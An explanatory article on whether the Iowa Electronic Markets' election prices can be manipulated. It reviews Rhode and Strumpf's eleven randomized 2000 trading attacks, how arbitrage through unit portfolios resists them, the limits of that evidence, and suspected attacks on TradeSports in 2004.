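# Can the Iowa Electronic Markets Be Manipulated? The 2000 Field Experiment and Related Evidence

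## How the Iowa markets work and what it would take to manipulate them

The Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM) are a small online exchange where people stake real money, up to $500 each, on election outcomes. Traders buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on the vote, and outsiders read the prices as forecasts. Someone who wants a candidate to look stronger could therefore try to push up the price of that candidate's contracts by buying them.

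The economists Rhode and Strumpf (2006) tested whether the market could be manipulated in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of them placed eleven sets of trades on the exchange, picking the side at random, to see how far prices would move and how fast they would come back. Prices moved, but most of the effect was gone within hours. The test was small, involving about $3,100 in total on one exchange in one election.

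### The exchange and its contracts

Business school faculty at the University of Iowa have run the exchange for research and teaching since the 1988 presidential election. The $500 limit dates from their early dealings with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures trading in the United States. In 1992 the CFTC told the university that its staff would not recommend enforcement action over that year's election markets. The university had described an academic project with unpaid operators, a $500 maximum and typical stakes of $25 or less. According to the CFTC's later summary (2014), the terms also limit each election market to 2,000 traders.

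The exchange still operates. Gruca and Rietz (2026), in *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*, reported the exchange's forecasts for the November 2026 midterm elections beside those of Kalshi, a much larger exchange. The investment limit has not risen. The prospectus for the Iowa Electronic Markets' *2026 U.S. House Control Winner-Takes-All Market* allows investments of $5 to $500. Inflation has reduced the limit's real value, since $500 in 1992 had the buying power of about $845 in 2014.

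For a presidential election, the IEM lists two kinds of contract. A winner-take-all contract pays $1 if its candidate wins the popular vote and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the candidate a 60% chance should pay up to 60 cents for it, so people read the price as a probability. A vote-share contract pays $1 times the candidate's share of the vote, so its price forecasts that share. The Electoral College plays no part, so under the rules of the IEM's *2000 U.S. Presidential Election Winner-Takes-All Market*, Al Gore's contract paid $1 although George W. Bush became president.

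Both prices depend on the same vote, but the winner-take-all price can move much more. In a close race, one extra point of vote share can turn a likely loser into a likely winner, so news that barely shifts the vote-share price can shift the winner-take-all price by several cents. Rhode and Strumpf found that in 2000 the average price range within a day was 0.5 cents for vote-share contracts and 3.8 cents for winner-take-all contracts.

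### What counts as manipulation

US securities law treats manipulation as a way of misleading other investors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 describes it as trading that raises or depresses a price in order to induce others to buy or sell. The familiar case is the "pump and dump", in which someone seeks to profit at other investors' expense by talking up a stock, perhaps pushing its price higher with a few well-timed purchases, and then selling to the people who believed the story.

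People may want to move an election price for reasons other than such profit, so Rhode and Strumpf define manipulation in terms of price alone. Fundamentals are any information that bears on what a contract will finally pay, such as a new poll or a bad debate. A speculative attack is a trade meant to change the price and not based on fundamentals. A successful manipulation is a speculative attack that changes the price as intended. For most aims the change has to last, because a price that reverts within hours will influence few voters, though an attacker who only wants a headline may need much less time.

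Rhode and Strumpf argue that a manipulator's success usually depends on what other traders come to believe. Suppose an attacker buys heavily and drives a contract from 50 cents to 55. If the other traders haven't changed their view of the election, they will sell at 55 and push the price back to near 50, and the attacker will lose money when selling. But if they suspect that the buyer knows something, or expect more buying to follow, they will hold back from selling, and the price can stay up without further spending.

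An outside observer will often struggle to recognise attempted manipulation, because a large, badly timed order may also come from someone hedging a bet in another market or someone curious to see how much the market can absorb.

### Why someone might pay to move a forecast

A manipulator may find the trades worthwhile even at a loss. In Rhode and Strumpf's example, a trader sells a candidate's contracts to make the candidate look weak, hoping that undecided voters will notice, directly or through the press. Another trader might hope that a false election price will affect the stock market. Trying this on the IEM costs little, since a trader can lose no more from a single account than the money deposited and any profits made.

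It is much less clear that the votes would move in the direction the attacker wants. Berg and Rietz, in *Market Design, Manipulation, and Accuracy in Political Prediction Markets*, describe a debate, unresolved since the 1950s, over whether voters join the candidate they expect to win (the bandwagon effect) or the favourite's supporters grow complacent and stay home while the trailing candidate's supporters rally (the underdog effect). In 1996 the vote-share market at one point had Bill Clinton 18.7 percentage points ahead of Bob Dole, a gap that could have discouraged Dole's voters or made Clinton's complacent. Berg and Rietz see the same uncertainty in a close race, where nobody knows whether moving a forecast from 51% to 52% would bring a candidate's supporters out or keep them home. They also note that few people trade in these markets. The 2012 vote-share market had 197 active traders,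 while nearly 127 million people voted for the two main candidates.

All this makes it unlikely that an attack on the IEM would swing an election. Someone might still try, since an attacker only has to believe in the bandwagon effect. A distorted price would also mislead anyone who relies on the forecast, even if no votes change.

### How unit portfolios resist an attack

Berg and Rietz, who both work at the university that runs the exchange, attribute its resistance to manipulation to two design features. One is the $500 limit. The other is the unit portfolio, a set of one contract on each candidate in a market, which the exchange always sells or buys back for $1. A complete set always pays $1 because exactly one winner-take-all contract pays $1 and vote shares add up to 100%. *Objects Traded in the IEM*, a page of the exchange's manual, explains that the exchange neither gains nor loses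 by issuing new contracts because they enter circulation only in complete sets.

Berg and Rietz use an example from the 2012 winner-take-all market to show what a manipulator faces. The bid is the highest price anyone is currently offering to pay for a contract, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell one.

| Contract | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | $0.51 | $0.52 |
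| Romney | $0.48 | $0.49 |

At these prices nobody can make a riskless profit. A trader who buys a unit portfolio for $1 and sells both contracts at the bids gets back $0.99. An attacker who wants Obama to look stronger might buy all the Obama contracts on sale at $0.52 and then leave a standing bid at $0.53. The two bids would then add up to $1.01, so anyone could buy a unit portfolio from the exchange for $1, sell the Obama contract to the attacker for $0.53 and the Romney contract to the highest Romney bidder for $0.48, and keep $0.01 whatever the election result.

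The profit is only a cent per portfolio, but the trade requires no opinion about the election and hardly any capital. Someone with $10 can buy ten portfolios, sell the contracts for $10.10 and start again at once. The $500 limit therefore constrains the attacker, who could buy at most 943 contracts at 53 cents, but not the arbitrageurs. If the attacker spent the whole account, the arbitrageurs would earn $9.43 in total.

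A more careful attacker would trade both contracts. To raise Obama's price and keep it there, the attacker must buy all the Obama contracts on offer near the old price, at 52 cents or more each. The attacker must also fill the Romney bids, by buying unit portfolios for $1 and selling the Romney half for 48 cents. Each sale leaves the attacker with an Obama contract at a net cost of 52 cents, the same as buying it directly. If the two queues are the same size, raising the price therefore costs about twice as much as it would in a market for Obama contracts alone. With 300 contracts in each queue, for example, the cost is $312 instead of $156. A single account then has $188 left to defend the new price against traders who think it is wrong. The exchange Intrade kept its Obama and Romney markets separate, so an attacker there could have moved one price without touching the other.

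Even a smaller push forces the attacker to buy Obama contracts from two groups of traders. Suppose the attacker raises the Obama bid only to 51.5 cents, which opens no riskless profit. People who want to sell Obama will now sell to the attacker, because buying a Romney contract at 49 cents and returning the pair to the exchange for $1 brings them only 51 cents. People who want to buy Romney will also trade with the attacker, because they can buy a unit portfolio for $1 and sell the Obama half at 51.5 cents, which gets them a Romney contract for 48.5 cents instead of 49.

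### What arbitrage cannot correct

Arbitrage forces the two prices to add up to about $1, but it doesn't determine what each price should be, since 60 and 40 cents would do as well as 51 and 49. Arbitrage can even spread the effect of an attack from one contract to the other. In the example, the arbitrageurs sell a Romney contract every time they sell an Obama contract. If the Romney bids at 48 cents run out before the attacker's money does, and the next bid is 47, the bids for the two contracts add up to $1 again. The riskless profit then disappears, with Obama's price still where the attacker wanted it.

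Only traders who bet on their own view of the election can bring the price level back, and they take much more risk. Suppose an attack has moved Obama to 60 cents and Romney to 40, and a trader still gives Romney a 49% chance. With $500 the trader can buy 1,250 Romney contracts, for an expected gain of $112.50. But by the trader's own estimate, holding the contracts until the election carries a 51% chance of losing the entire $500, and the money stays tied up until then unless the price recovers first. The vote-share market is less risky for these traders. A trader who buys a contract at 40 cents and expects the candidate to take 49% of the vote will profit unless the candidate falls at least nine points short of that forecast.

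The correction also depends on relatively few people. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) found that many traders in the 1988 market showed biased judgment, yet the market forecast the result better than the polls. The paper attributes this to the marginal traders, whose buying and selling sets the price, rather than the average trader. A manipulated price lasts until enough of these marginal traders notice it, disagree with it and have money free to bet against it.

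The $500 limit binds them just as it binds the attacker. Berg and Rietz stress that the limit protects the market, because one account is tiny next to the $210,633 that traders with access to the market had invested in 2000. The limit may also help by shaping what traders expect. Rhode and Strumpf point out that IEM traders need not fear that a single rich speculator will keep buying and hold the price up alone. Traders would find it harder to rule out a group of people with one account each.

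The small scale of the Iowa markets could also make them easier to manipulate. When Victoria University of Wellington asked the CFTC for permission to run a similar market, it proposed a limit of $850 and up to 5,000 traders per contract, partly because thin trading can give individual users an outsized effect on prices. Most IEM accounts hold far less than the maximum. According to a University of Iowa release on Newswise during the 2000 campaign, almost 4,000 accounts held about $86,000 in total, or roughly $22 each. One manipulator with a full account had as much to spend as about 23 average traders.

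The defences also depend on how busy the market is. In the 2000 presidential markets, the typical gap between bid and ask was less than half a cent, so even a small push could open a riskless profit. On 31 January 2026, nine months before the midterms, the bids on the five contracts in the IEM's market on control of Congress added up to only 78 cents, according to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information* page. Someone could have raised the bid on the leading outcome, a Democratic House with a Republican Senate, from 51 cents to 73 without offering anyone a riskless profit. Traders then held only 1,297 complete sets of contracts, worth $1,297 in all, so a single $500 account would have been large by comparison.

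## The 2000 field experiment and how prices responded

Rhode and Strumpf knew when each attack began and that it was not based on any information, because one of them made the trades. They described the results in a February 2006 draft, which Strumpf still lists as a working paper.

### The eleven attacks

The experimenter followed written rules, which an outside board received before the first trade. Under these rules, the experimenter would make eleven attacks roughly ten days apart, starting on 20 July 2000, 110 days before the election. The hundredths digit of the previous day's Dow Jones Industrial Average determined whether each attack favoured Al Gore or George W. Bush. This kept the experimenter from choosing, even unconsciously, the candidate whose price was about to rise anyway.

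Rhode and Strumpf attacked the winner-take-all market alone four times, the vote-share market alone three times, and both at once four times. They reasoned that a trader with new inside information would want to profit in both markets, while someone without a financial motive might trade in only one. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) count the experiment as 15 bets in two linked markets and consider their own, much larger study better able to detect lasting effects.

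Each attack began at 8 pm or 11:15 pm Central time and usually took 15 to 30 minutes. The late hour favoured the attacker because few other traders were likely to be watching, and those who were would find it hard to rule out that the buyer had heard some late news. A false price might therefore last until morning, so a quick recovery would be stronger evidence that the market resists manipulation.

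In the winner-take-all market, an experimenter attacking in favour of Bush first bought $160 of Bush contracts at the prices sellers were asking or, if it was cheaper, bought unit portfolios and sold the Gore half. The experimenter then placed two supporting orders of $80 each, one to buy more Bush contracts at 0.6 cents below the last ask and the other to sell Gore contracts at 0.6 cents above the last bid. These orders could absorb trades by people who disagreed with the new price, though some expired unfilled. In the vote-share market, all the amounts were half as large.

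The largest of the eleven attacks came on 28 October, when the experimenter sold every contract on hand, nearly all of them Gore contracts, for $566.

The purchases and sales totaled $3,116, about 2% of the trading volume in the two markets. Individual attacks were large for a single evening. A typical winner-take-all attack involved $240, or 28% of an average day's trading, and a typical vote-share attack involved $120, nearly twice that market's daily average of $66. But Berg and Rietz point out that dozens of other traders placed bigger orders.

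For each attack, the table shows how the prices of the contracts the experimenter traded changed over the 15 to 30 minutes the attack took. It leaves out the Reform Party contract, which both markets also listed but the attacks barely touched.

| Date | Favoured | Total traded | Winner-take-all price | Vote-share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Bush | $229 | Gore −7.4¢, Bush +0.9¢ | not attacked |
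| 30 July | Gore | $140 | not attacked | no change |
| 10 August | Gore | $486 | Gore +0.2¢, Bush −1.2¢ | Gore 0.0¢, Bush −2.5¢ |
| 28 August | Gore | $238 | Bush −1.2¢ | not attacked |
| 11 September | Gore | $121 | not attacked | Gore 0.0¢, Bush −0.7¢ |
| 20 September | Bush | $401 | Gore −0.5¢, Bush 0.0¢ | Gore −0.7¢ |
| 3 October | Gore | $313 | Gore +2.6¢, Bush −5.4¢ | not attacked |
| 14 October | Bush | $137 | not attacked | Gore 0.0¢, Bush +1.0¢ |
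| 23 October | Gore | $233 | Gore +3.1¢ | Gore +0.7¢, Bush −0.4¢ |
| 28 October | Bush | $566 | Gore −7.9¢ | Gore −1.7¢ |
| 4 November | Gore | $252 | Gore +6.5¢, Bush −3.0¢ | not attacked |

The total exceeds the $500 account limit because it counts the same money each time it went in or out, and because there was a second account. Miller (2004), in *Taking stock in the right candidate*, reported that Strumpf ran the experiment with the political scientist Tim Groseclose and that each opened a $500 account. Miller also wrote that they flipped a coin every day, which doesn't match the schedule in the paper. They finished about $500 ahead because, near the end, they were randomly assigned to buy Gore, then priced at about 25 cents, and he won the popular vote. An attacker who always had to favour the same candidate could not count on such luck.

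### Three ways traders could respond

Rhode and Strumpf wanted to know whether traders noticed the attacks and, if they did, whether they took them for news. The two markets help to separate the possibilities, since both depend on the same vote. When an attack hits only one of them, the other serves as a control market. For an attack that raises a price, the predictions are these:

| What traders do | Attacked market | Control market |
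|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | Price rises and stays up | No change |
| Traders watch and are persuaded | Price rises and stays up | Price rises |
| Traders watch and are not persuaded | Price rises, then falls back | No change |

A trader who finds a jump in Gore's vote-share price convincing should conclude that Gore is also more likely to win, and should pay more for his winner-take-all contract. Someone who doesn't believe the new price will sell in the vote-share market and not trade in the winner-take-all market.

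Attacks on both markets cannot separate the first two possibilities, because both prices would rise and stay up in either case.

### How the study measures reversion

To combine attacks on contracts with different prices, Rhode and Strumpf convert price changes into returns. They divide each change by the average of the old and new prices:

return = (new price − old price) ÷ ((new price + old price) ÷ 2)

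A move from 50 to 52 cents is a return of about 4%, which is the 2-cent change divided by the average price of 51 cents. A move back to 50 cents is a return of about −4%, so the two returns sum to exactly zero. Ordinary percentage changes, which divide by the starting price, would be 4% and about −3.8%, leaving a small remainder even though the price ended where it began.

The cumulative return is the running sum of these returns. Rhode and Strumpf started it 90 minutes before each attack and updated it every 15 minutes, using the last traded price. For selling attacks, they reversed the sign so that a positive number always means the price moved in the attacker's direction. They then averaged across attacks and judged whether an average differed from zero by comparing it with normal price movements, measured from about a day before each attack.

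### The average response

Prices moved at once. In the hour before an attack, the average price range was about 0.5 cents in the winner-take-all market and almost nothing in the vote-share market. Thirty minutes after the trades, the average change was 2.5 cents in the winner-take-all market and 0.3 cents in the vote-share market, roughly 60% of the range prices normally covered in a day. Rhode and Strumpf found a statistically significant initial effect in nine of the eleven attacks.

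Across all eleven, the average cumulative return in the attacked markets rose by about 4% in the first half hour and began to fall as soon as the trading stopped. Within two hours, half of the rise was gone, and the remainder was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Within twelve hours, the average return was back at zero. A contract that started at 50 cents would have risen to 52, fallen to 51 by about 10 pm or 1 am, and returned to 50 by the next morning.

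Prices would not recover in a completely unwatched market, since somebody has to trade to move them back. On average, then, the attacked markets followed the third pattern in the table, but individual cases differed greatly.

### Which attacks lasted longer

| Attacks | Number | Initial effect | Time until prices returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all only | 4 | 7% | About 5 hours |
| Vote-share only | 3 | Under 1% | Over 9 hours |
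| July to September | 6 | Modest | 2.5 hours |
| October and November | 5 | 8% | About 24 hours |
| Both markets | 4 | Levelled off at about 2% | About 24 hours |

The attacks on the winner-take-all market alone had a large effect that lasted two hours and then mostly disappeared. The vote-share attacks had a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect, but prices stayed where the attacker had put them for another nine hours before dropping back quickly. Given the starting times, that drop came between about five and nine in the morning. Rhode and Strumpf attribute the delay to low activity in the vote-share market.

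The late attacks are harder to explain. The winner-take-all market held $8,544 worth of unit portfolios at the first attack and $71,521 worth at the last, so traders had far more money to correct a false price. Yet five hours after the late attacks, about half of the 8% rise remained and was still statistically significant. After twelve hours, prices were still about 2% above their starting level. The average effect over all eleven attacks had reached zero by then, so prices after the earlier attacks must have been slightly below their starting level. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the newcomers who joined near the election were less experienced and easier to fool.

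Another possible explanation is that real news was moving prices in the same direction as the attacks. In all four late attacks that involved the winner-take-all market, Gore's price had already moved in the attack's direction over the previous three hours. On 28 October, for example, it had fallen by 4.4 cents before the sales that took off another 7.9, and on 4 November it had risen by 5.9 cents before gaining another 6.5. The side was chosen at random, so the match was not deliberate, but with only five late attacks a few coincidences can shape the average. The attack of 3 October also fell on the day of the first presidential debate. Finley (2000), in *Day-Traders Bet Real Bucks on Presidential Race*, reported that 1,800 Gore and 4,400 Bush contracts changed hands that day, compared with sometimes only a few hundred on a regular day. If opinion was shifting on these dates, there was no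 reason to expect all of the price change to reverse.

The late effect may also be large partly because Gore's winner-take-all contract had become cheap by the end of the campaign. A rise of 3 cents is a return of about 6% on a contract that starts at 50 cents and about 11% on one that starts at 25 cents.

The attacks on both markets affected prices for about a day. Of the slow recoveries, Rhode and Strumpf find this one the easiest to understand. An insider would trade in both markets, so other traders had more reason to suspect that the attacker knew something. The result fits that account, but it comes from four attacks and the margins of error are wide.

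The seven attacks that favoured Gore also took about a day to wear off. Rhode and Strumpf mention partisan sentiment among traders as a possible reason but don't argue for it. Three of the seven were late attacks, so the effects of late attacks and pro-Gore attacks may have faded slowly for the same reason. The size of the initial jump does not explain the difference in speed, because attacks on a single market and attacks that favoured Bush both produced average rises of more than 4%, and those rises disappeared faster.

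### Did traders believe the attacks?

Reversion shows that someone eventually traded against the attacks, but other traders might have believed the manipulated prices for a while. Rhode and Strumpf could check this with the control market in the seven attacks that hit only one market. They first needed to know how far the control price should move if traders believed the manipulated price.

They start from a simple model in which each day's news pushes a candidate's support up or down at random. The more days remain, the more a lead can change, and the typical size of the change grows with the square root of the number of days. A small lead is therefore worth little in the winner-take-all market in July and a great deal in November. Using daily closing prices from 2000, they fitted this equation for the Democratic contracts:

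z(winner-take-all price) = −0.012 + 40.188 × z(vote-share price) ÷ √(days to the election)

The function z converts a price into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A price of 50 cents becomes 0, and 84 cents becomes about 1. The equation accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the converted winner-take-all prices.

Suppose the election is 25 days away and Gore's vote-share price is 51 cents. The square root of 25 is 5, so the equation multiplies z by about 8.04. For 51 cents, z is 0.025. Multiplying and then subtracting 0.012 gives 0.189, which converts back to a winner-take-all price of about 57.5 cents. If an attack raises the vote-share price to 51.7 cents, z becomes 0.043, the same calculation gives 0.331, and the winner-take-all price should be about 63 cents. If traders believe the 0.7-cent rise in the vote-share price, the winner-take-all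 price should rise by more than 5 cents.

Actual prices around that time were close to these. On 12 October, 26 days before the election, Radio Iowa's *electronic market shows potential for historic election* (2000) reported that Gore led 55 to 45 in the winner-take-all market and that the vote-share market was in a virtual dead heat. In the equation, a winner-take-all price of 55 cents corresponds to a vote-share price of about 50.7.

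Prices in the control markets rose by an average of about half a percent in the first half hour, which was not statistically significant. Within 45 minutes their cumulative return was slightly negative, while prices in the attacked markets were still well above their starting level.

Rhode and Strumpf also ran a version of the test that accounts for the size of each attack. They used the equation to calculate the return that the attacked price implied for the control market, and subtracted it from the control market's actual return. Before the attacks the difference stayed near zero, so the two markets normally moved together. Just after the attacks it turned negative because the control price had not moved with the attacked price, and it shrank again as the attacked price came back.

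The test is much more sensitive when the attack is on the vote-share market than when it is on the winner-take-all market. At 25 days, the equation converts an average vote-share change of 0.3 cents into a winner-take-all change of about 2.4 cents, which would be easy to see. Even a 7% rise in the winner-take-all price implies a change of only about half a cent in the vote-share market. Over the seven attacks together, the control price would have risen by very roughly 2% if traders had believed the manipulated prices. The observed change was only half a percent, which is evidence against the idea that most traders were persuaded.

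This evidence is weaker than it would be if the vote-share attacks had reversed quickly. Those three attacks are the sensitive half of the test, but prices did not move for nine hours after them. The winner-take-all price may have stayed the same because traders saw the vote-share price and dismissed it, or because they had not looked at it yet. The four attacks on both markets looked most like inside information, but they left no control market, so the test cannot show whether the traders who let those prices stand for a day believed them.

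## What the experiment can and cannot show

Rhode and Strumpf concluded from the Iowa attacks and evidence on two other markets that manipulating political markets for more than a short period is "difficult and expensive". In the abstract of their February 2006 draft, which they marked "Preliminary", they write that every attack they studied produced a measurable price change. But in the body they count such a change in nine of the eleven Iowa attacks, and their table lists no change for 30 July. They dropped the word "every" from the abstract of another 2006 version. Berg and Rietz cited a 2008 version as a University of Kansas working paper.

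According to the University of Iowa press release *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* (2013), the two researchers "tried and failed". That is fair if the aim was a lasting change, but an attacker who only wanted a false price for an hour would usually have got one.

### Were the trades large?

Rhode and Strumpf call their trades large, while Berg and Rietz say they were not. Both can be right, because Rhode and Strumpf compare a whole attack with an average day's trading, while Berg and Rietz compare single orders and count hundreds that were larger than the experimenter's. Over the 110 days of the experiment, 300 larger orders would be fewer than three a day. The experimenter also split each attack into several orders, so each order was smaller than the whole attack.

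An order's size is a poor guide to its effect on the price, as Berg and Rietz explain in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). A bid below the lowest ask, however large, waits in the queue and doesn't change the traded price. An order to buy at the best available price takes only the contracts on offer at that price, and the exchange cancels the rest of the order. Only a bid above the lowest ask, or an ask below the highest bid, can use up the contracts at the best price and continue trading at the next. In the 2004 winner-take-all market, fewer than 1.2% of the 179,930 bids and asks did so. The largest price rise, 11 cents, came from a bid for 100 contracts, and the largest drop, 3.8 cents, came from an ask for 530.

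Many of the larger orders in 2000 may therefore have moved prices less than the experimenter did. The price changes, at roughly 60% of the normal daily range, are better evidence that the attacks were strong enough to test the market. But Berg and Rietz's count shows that traders were used to orders of this size. The account limit kept the experimenter from testing how they would respond to orders far outside their experience.

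### What eleven attacks can detect

Two hours after the attacks, the average cumulative return was about 2%, half its peak. Rhode and Strumpf could no longer distinguish it from zero, but the effect had not necessarily disappeared. They treat a return as significant when it is more than two standard errors from zero. Since 2% is within two standard errors of zero, it is also within two standard errors of the 4% peak. The two-hour figure alone is therefore as compatible with no reversion as with complete reversion, and the best single estimate is still that half the effect remained.

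The estimated effect had reached zero by twelve hours, but by then ordinary news had also had more time to move prices. If news typically moves a winner-take-all price by 2.5 cents over a day, which would fit the average daily range of 3.8 cents, then averaging over the eight attacks that involved this market leaves a standard error of about 0.9 cents (2.5/√8). Halving that error would have taken 32 attacks. A lasting effect would have to exceed about 1.8 cents to be distinguishable from noise, and the initial effect was only 2.5 cents. A permanent distortion of 1 cent could easily have gone undetected.

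The four attacks on both markets add little independent evidence, because the same news moves both prices. All eleven attacks also took place during one election and involved many of the same traders.

Still, there is positive evidence that prices reverted. The average return fell all the way back to zero, whereas a price that had settled at its new level would have been as likely to rise as to fall. A similar price rise on the same exchange twenty years later also reversed quickly. Gruca and Rietz (2023), in *Peering into the Black Box*, describe a trader who placed 18 orders, for a total of more than 16 million of Joe Biden's winner-take-all contracts, within 20 minutes on 15 October 2020. Only 637 contracts were traded, for $512. The price rose from 78.2 to 85.0 cents, and within two hours sellers were asking 77.7. The trader may simply have wanted the contracts, but the other traders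 faced much the same problem as in 2000.

### Price moves before the attacks

Rhode and Strumpf report little trend in average returns before the attacks. But their calculation starts only 90 minutes before each attack, so it omits the first half of the three-hour moves that preceded some attacks. The four largest moves in Gore's winner-take-all price were all in the direction of the attack.

| Date | Gore, three hours before | Gore, during the attack |
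|---|---|---|
| 20 July | −9.2¢ | −7.4¢ |
| 23 October | +3.3¢ | +3.1¢ |
| 28 October | −4.4¢ | −7.9¢ |
| 4 November | +5.9¢ | +6.5¢ |

The two findings are compatible if most of the earlier movement was over before the calculation began. That seems likely, since the average price range in this market was only about half a cent in the hour before an attack.

Of the eight attacks that involved the winner-take-all market, six followed a price move in the same direction as the attack and one followed a move in the opposite direction. In the eighth, the two candidates' contracts gave conflicting signals. If matches and mismatches were equally likely, at least six of the seven clear cases would match about one time in sixteen, so this pattern could well be luck.

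How earlier price moves affect the estimates depends on what caused them. If news was still reaching the market, the attack would look more powerful than it was, and the reversion slower. But if the earlier move was a passing fluctuation, the price would have bounced back anyway, and some of the recovery would not be due to traders resisting the attack.

The July case looks more like a fluctuation than a response to news. Gore's price fell by 9.2 cents while Bush's did not change, and real news about a race between two main candidates should have moved both. On 4 November, Gore's price rose by 5.9 cents and Bush's fell by 9.5, as one would expect from news. Starting the calculation three hours before each attack would have shown how much these moves affect the average.

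Rhode and Strumpf also rely on the last traded price, which doesn't change when nobody trades. In an example from the Hahn and Tetlock chapter, two traders drove John Kerry's vote-share price from 48.8 to 70 cents in six minutes with a series of small trades on the evening of 7 October 2004. By 10:18 pm someone was again offering the contract at 48.2 cents, but the last traded price stayed at 65 cents until 1:36 am. Gruca and Rietz (2024), in *Iowa Electronic Markets*, describe the same problem in August 2024, when one trader's large bids left "stale" prices on display after the bids and asks had recovered.

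The attacks in 2000 may therefore have fooled traders for less than the nine hours during which vote-share prices did not change. But anyone who looked up only the last price would have been misled for all nine hours.

### Sustained attacks and rumours

Each attack was a one-off, so the experiment shows that prices did not stay up by themselves, but it does not measure the cost of holding them up. Rhode and Strumpf's word "expensive" is therefore an inference. A persistent attacker would have to buy whatever sceptical traders chose to sell, and nobody knows how much that would have been. Traders might learn from repeated attacks to sell sooner, or they might run out of money to bet against the attacker.

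Traders may have made a loosely coordinated attempt to manipulate the IEM in 1996, when Pat Buchanan was running for the Republican presidential nomination. His website listed trading on the IEM among the ways supporters could help. According to the Hahn and Tetlock chapter, on 27 February one trader spent $348 on Buchanan contracts, contributing to a 4-cent rise, and sold at least some of them for $98 later that day. Several new traders then caused another rise of about 4 cents, which also reversed within the day. Three states were holding primaries, and Berg and Rietz could not tell whether the new traders were manipulating the price, making mistakes or reacting to early exit polls.

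A real campaign would probably concentrate on the final weeks, when the attacks of 2000 took about a day to wear off. The attack of 4 November moved Gore's price almost as far as the attack of 20 July, even though the winner-take-all market had grown and the attack amounted to only 0.4% of its value, compared with 2.7% in July. If such effects really last a day, one attack each evening might keep a price distorted through the last weekend before an election, but the experimenter did not try this.

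The experiment was also limited to trades with no story to explain them. On 12 February 2004, the Drudge Report, a news website, published an unconfirmed claim about Kerry's private life. Within ten minutes, the price of his contract in the IEM's market on the Democratic nomination had dropped from 95 to 75 cents. Two days later it had recovered only to 86. Someone who spread a rumour while trading on it might affect prices much more than the experimenter did with purchases alone.

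### The mispricing on election night

Traders in 2000 also kept a price badly wrong for hours without any attack. At midnight on election night, the vote-share market had Bush slightly behind. At 1:20 am Central time, the television networks declared that he had won the Electoral College, and his winner-take-all price rose to nearly $1, although the contract depended on the popular vote. Between 3:30 and 4:20 am, Gore took the lead in the official count as well. His contract was now very likely to pay $1, but it still cost almost nothing. Traders corrected the price only slowly over the day after the election.

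Rhode and Strumpf think traders mistakenly believed the contract depended on the Electoral College rather than the popular vote. The two had last produced different winners in 1888, so few traders would ever have needed to know the difference. Trading unit portfolios could not correct the mistake, because a Bush price near $1 and a Gore price near zero still add up to about $1.

Prices reverted after the experiment's attacks because enough traders had a reasonable idea of what the contracts were worth, and the price from an hour earlier was a good guide. On election night, too many traders shared the same mistake about the rules, and the few who had read them could not correct the price quickly. An attack that exploited such a mistake might affect prices for longer than any of the eleven in the experiment did.

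### What the forecasting record adds

Berg and Rietz also argue that the exchange's forecasts should have been less accurate if someone had been manipulating prices successfully over long periods. The IEM was closer to the final result than 74% of 964 national polls, and its forecasts on the eve of presidential elections missed by an average of 1.13 percentage points. Gruca and Rietz, who include later elections up to 2020, give an average error of 1.34 points.

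The exchange's accuracy record is reasonable evidence against a large distortion that lasts until the election. It is very little evidence against brief ones, as Berg and Rietz acknowledge in the Hahn and Tetlock chapter. A price that is wrong for a day in October and then recovers leaves the election-eve forecast unchanged. The comparison with polls covers more of the campaign, but one day's wrong price affects only the comparisons that use it. Kerry's false price of 65 cents became the official closing price for 7 October 2004, with little effect on the exchange's accuracy record.

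Small distortions could go unnoticed even if they were permanent. In the experiment, the vote-share price moved by an average of 0.3 cents, which shifts the forecast by 0.3 percentage points, well within its usual error.

The accuracy figures also come from vote-share markets, whereas the attacks had their largest effects in the winner-take-all market. Berg and Rietz explain that we can check a vote-share forecast against the result but not a probability forecast. If a candidate priced at 60 cents wins, nobody can tell whether 55 cents would have been the better forecast.

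In theory, a very effective manipulator could make the forecasts more accurate by moving votes until the result matched the false price. Berg and Rietz think this unlikely because the manipulation would have to last a long time, and other traders would have to find changing the election result more worthwhile than betting against the false price.

A good record in busy markets may not carry over to quiet ones. On 29 September 2024, prices in the IEM's vote-share market implied that the Democrats would win the popular vote by 9 points, but Donald Trump won it by about 1.5. Traders had exchanged only 3,772 contracts in that market in sixteen months. Nothing suggests that manipulation caused the error, but a manipulator faces fewer opposing traders in a market with so little trading.

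Searching old price data for sudden reversals would not settle the matter either. Rumours and typing errors also cause reversals, and as Berg and Rietz point out, a manipulation whose effect reverses quickly has failed. A successful manipulation would look like an ordinary change in traders' opinions.

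## Evidence from other prediction markets

### Suspected attacks

In the autumn of 2004, two sudden price drops on TradeSports, an online exchange in Dublin, led to accusations that someone was trying to help John Kerry by making George W. Bush look weak. The exchange's main election contract paid a fixed amount if Bush won, with prices quoted from 0 to 100. Its trading volume exceeded $15 million, and traders faced no limit as low as Iowa's $500. Rhode and Strumpf obtained a record of every trade around the two drops, but not the traders' names.

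| | 13 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 12.8 points | 44 points |
| Length of the attack | 14 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| Value of shares traded | $40,247 | $21,000 |
| Time after the attack until the effect was no longer significant | About 45 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Result if the seller bought back at once | Gain of at most $1,635 | Loss of at least $2,736 |

The October price fell from 54 to 10, but the average price during the attack was about 48, so at most about 15% of the shares sold for 10.

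TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's large trades caused the October drop, but the investor's motive is unknown. Rhode and Strumpf argue that the attack may have succeeded if its aim was publicity. The attacker may have lost only a few thousand dollars, and the attack drew coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. However, the newspaper was reporting a press release that blamed the drop on one investor, so many readers will have learned that someone was attacking the price, not that Bush was losing.

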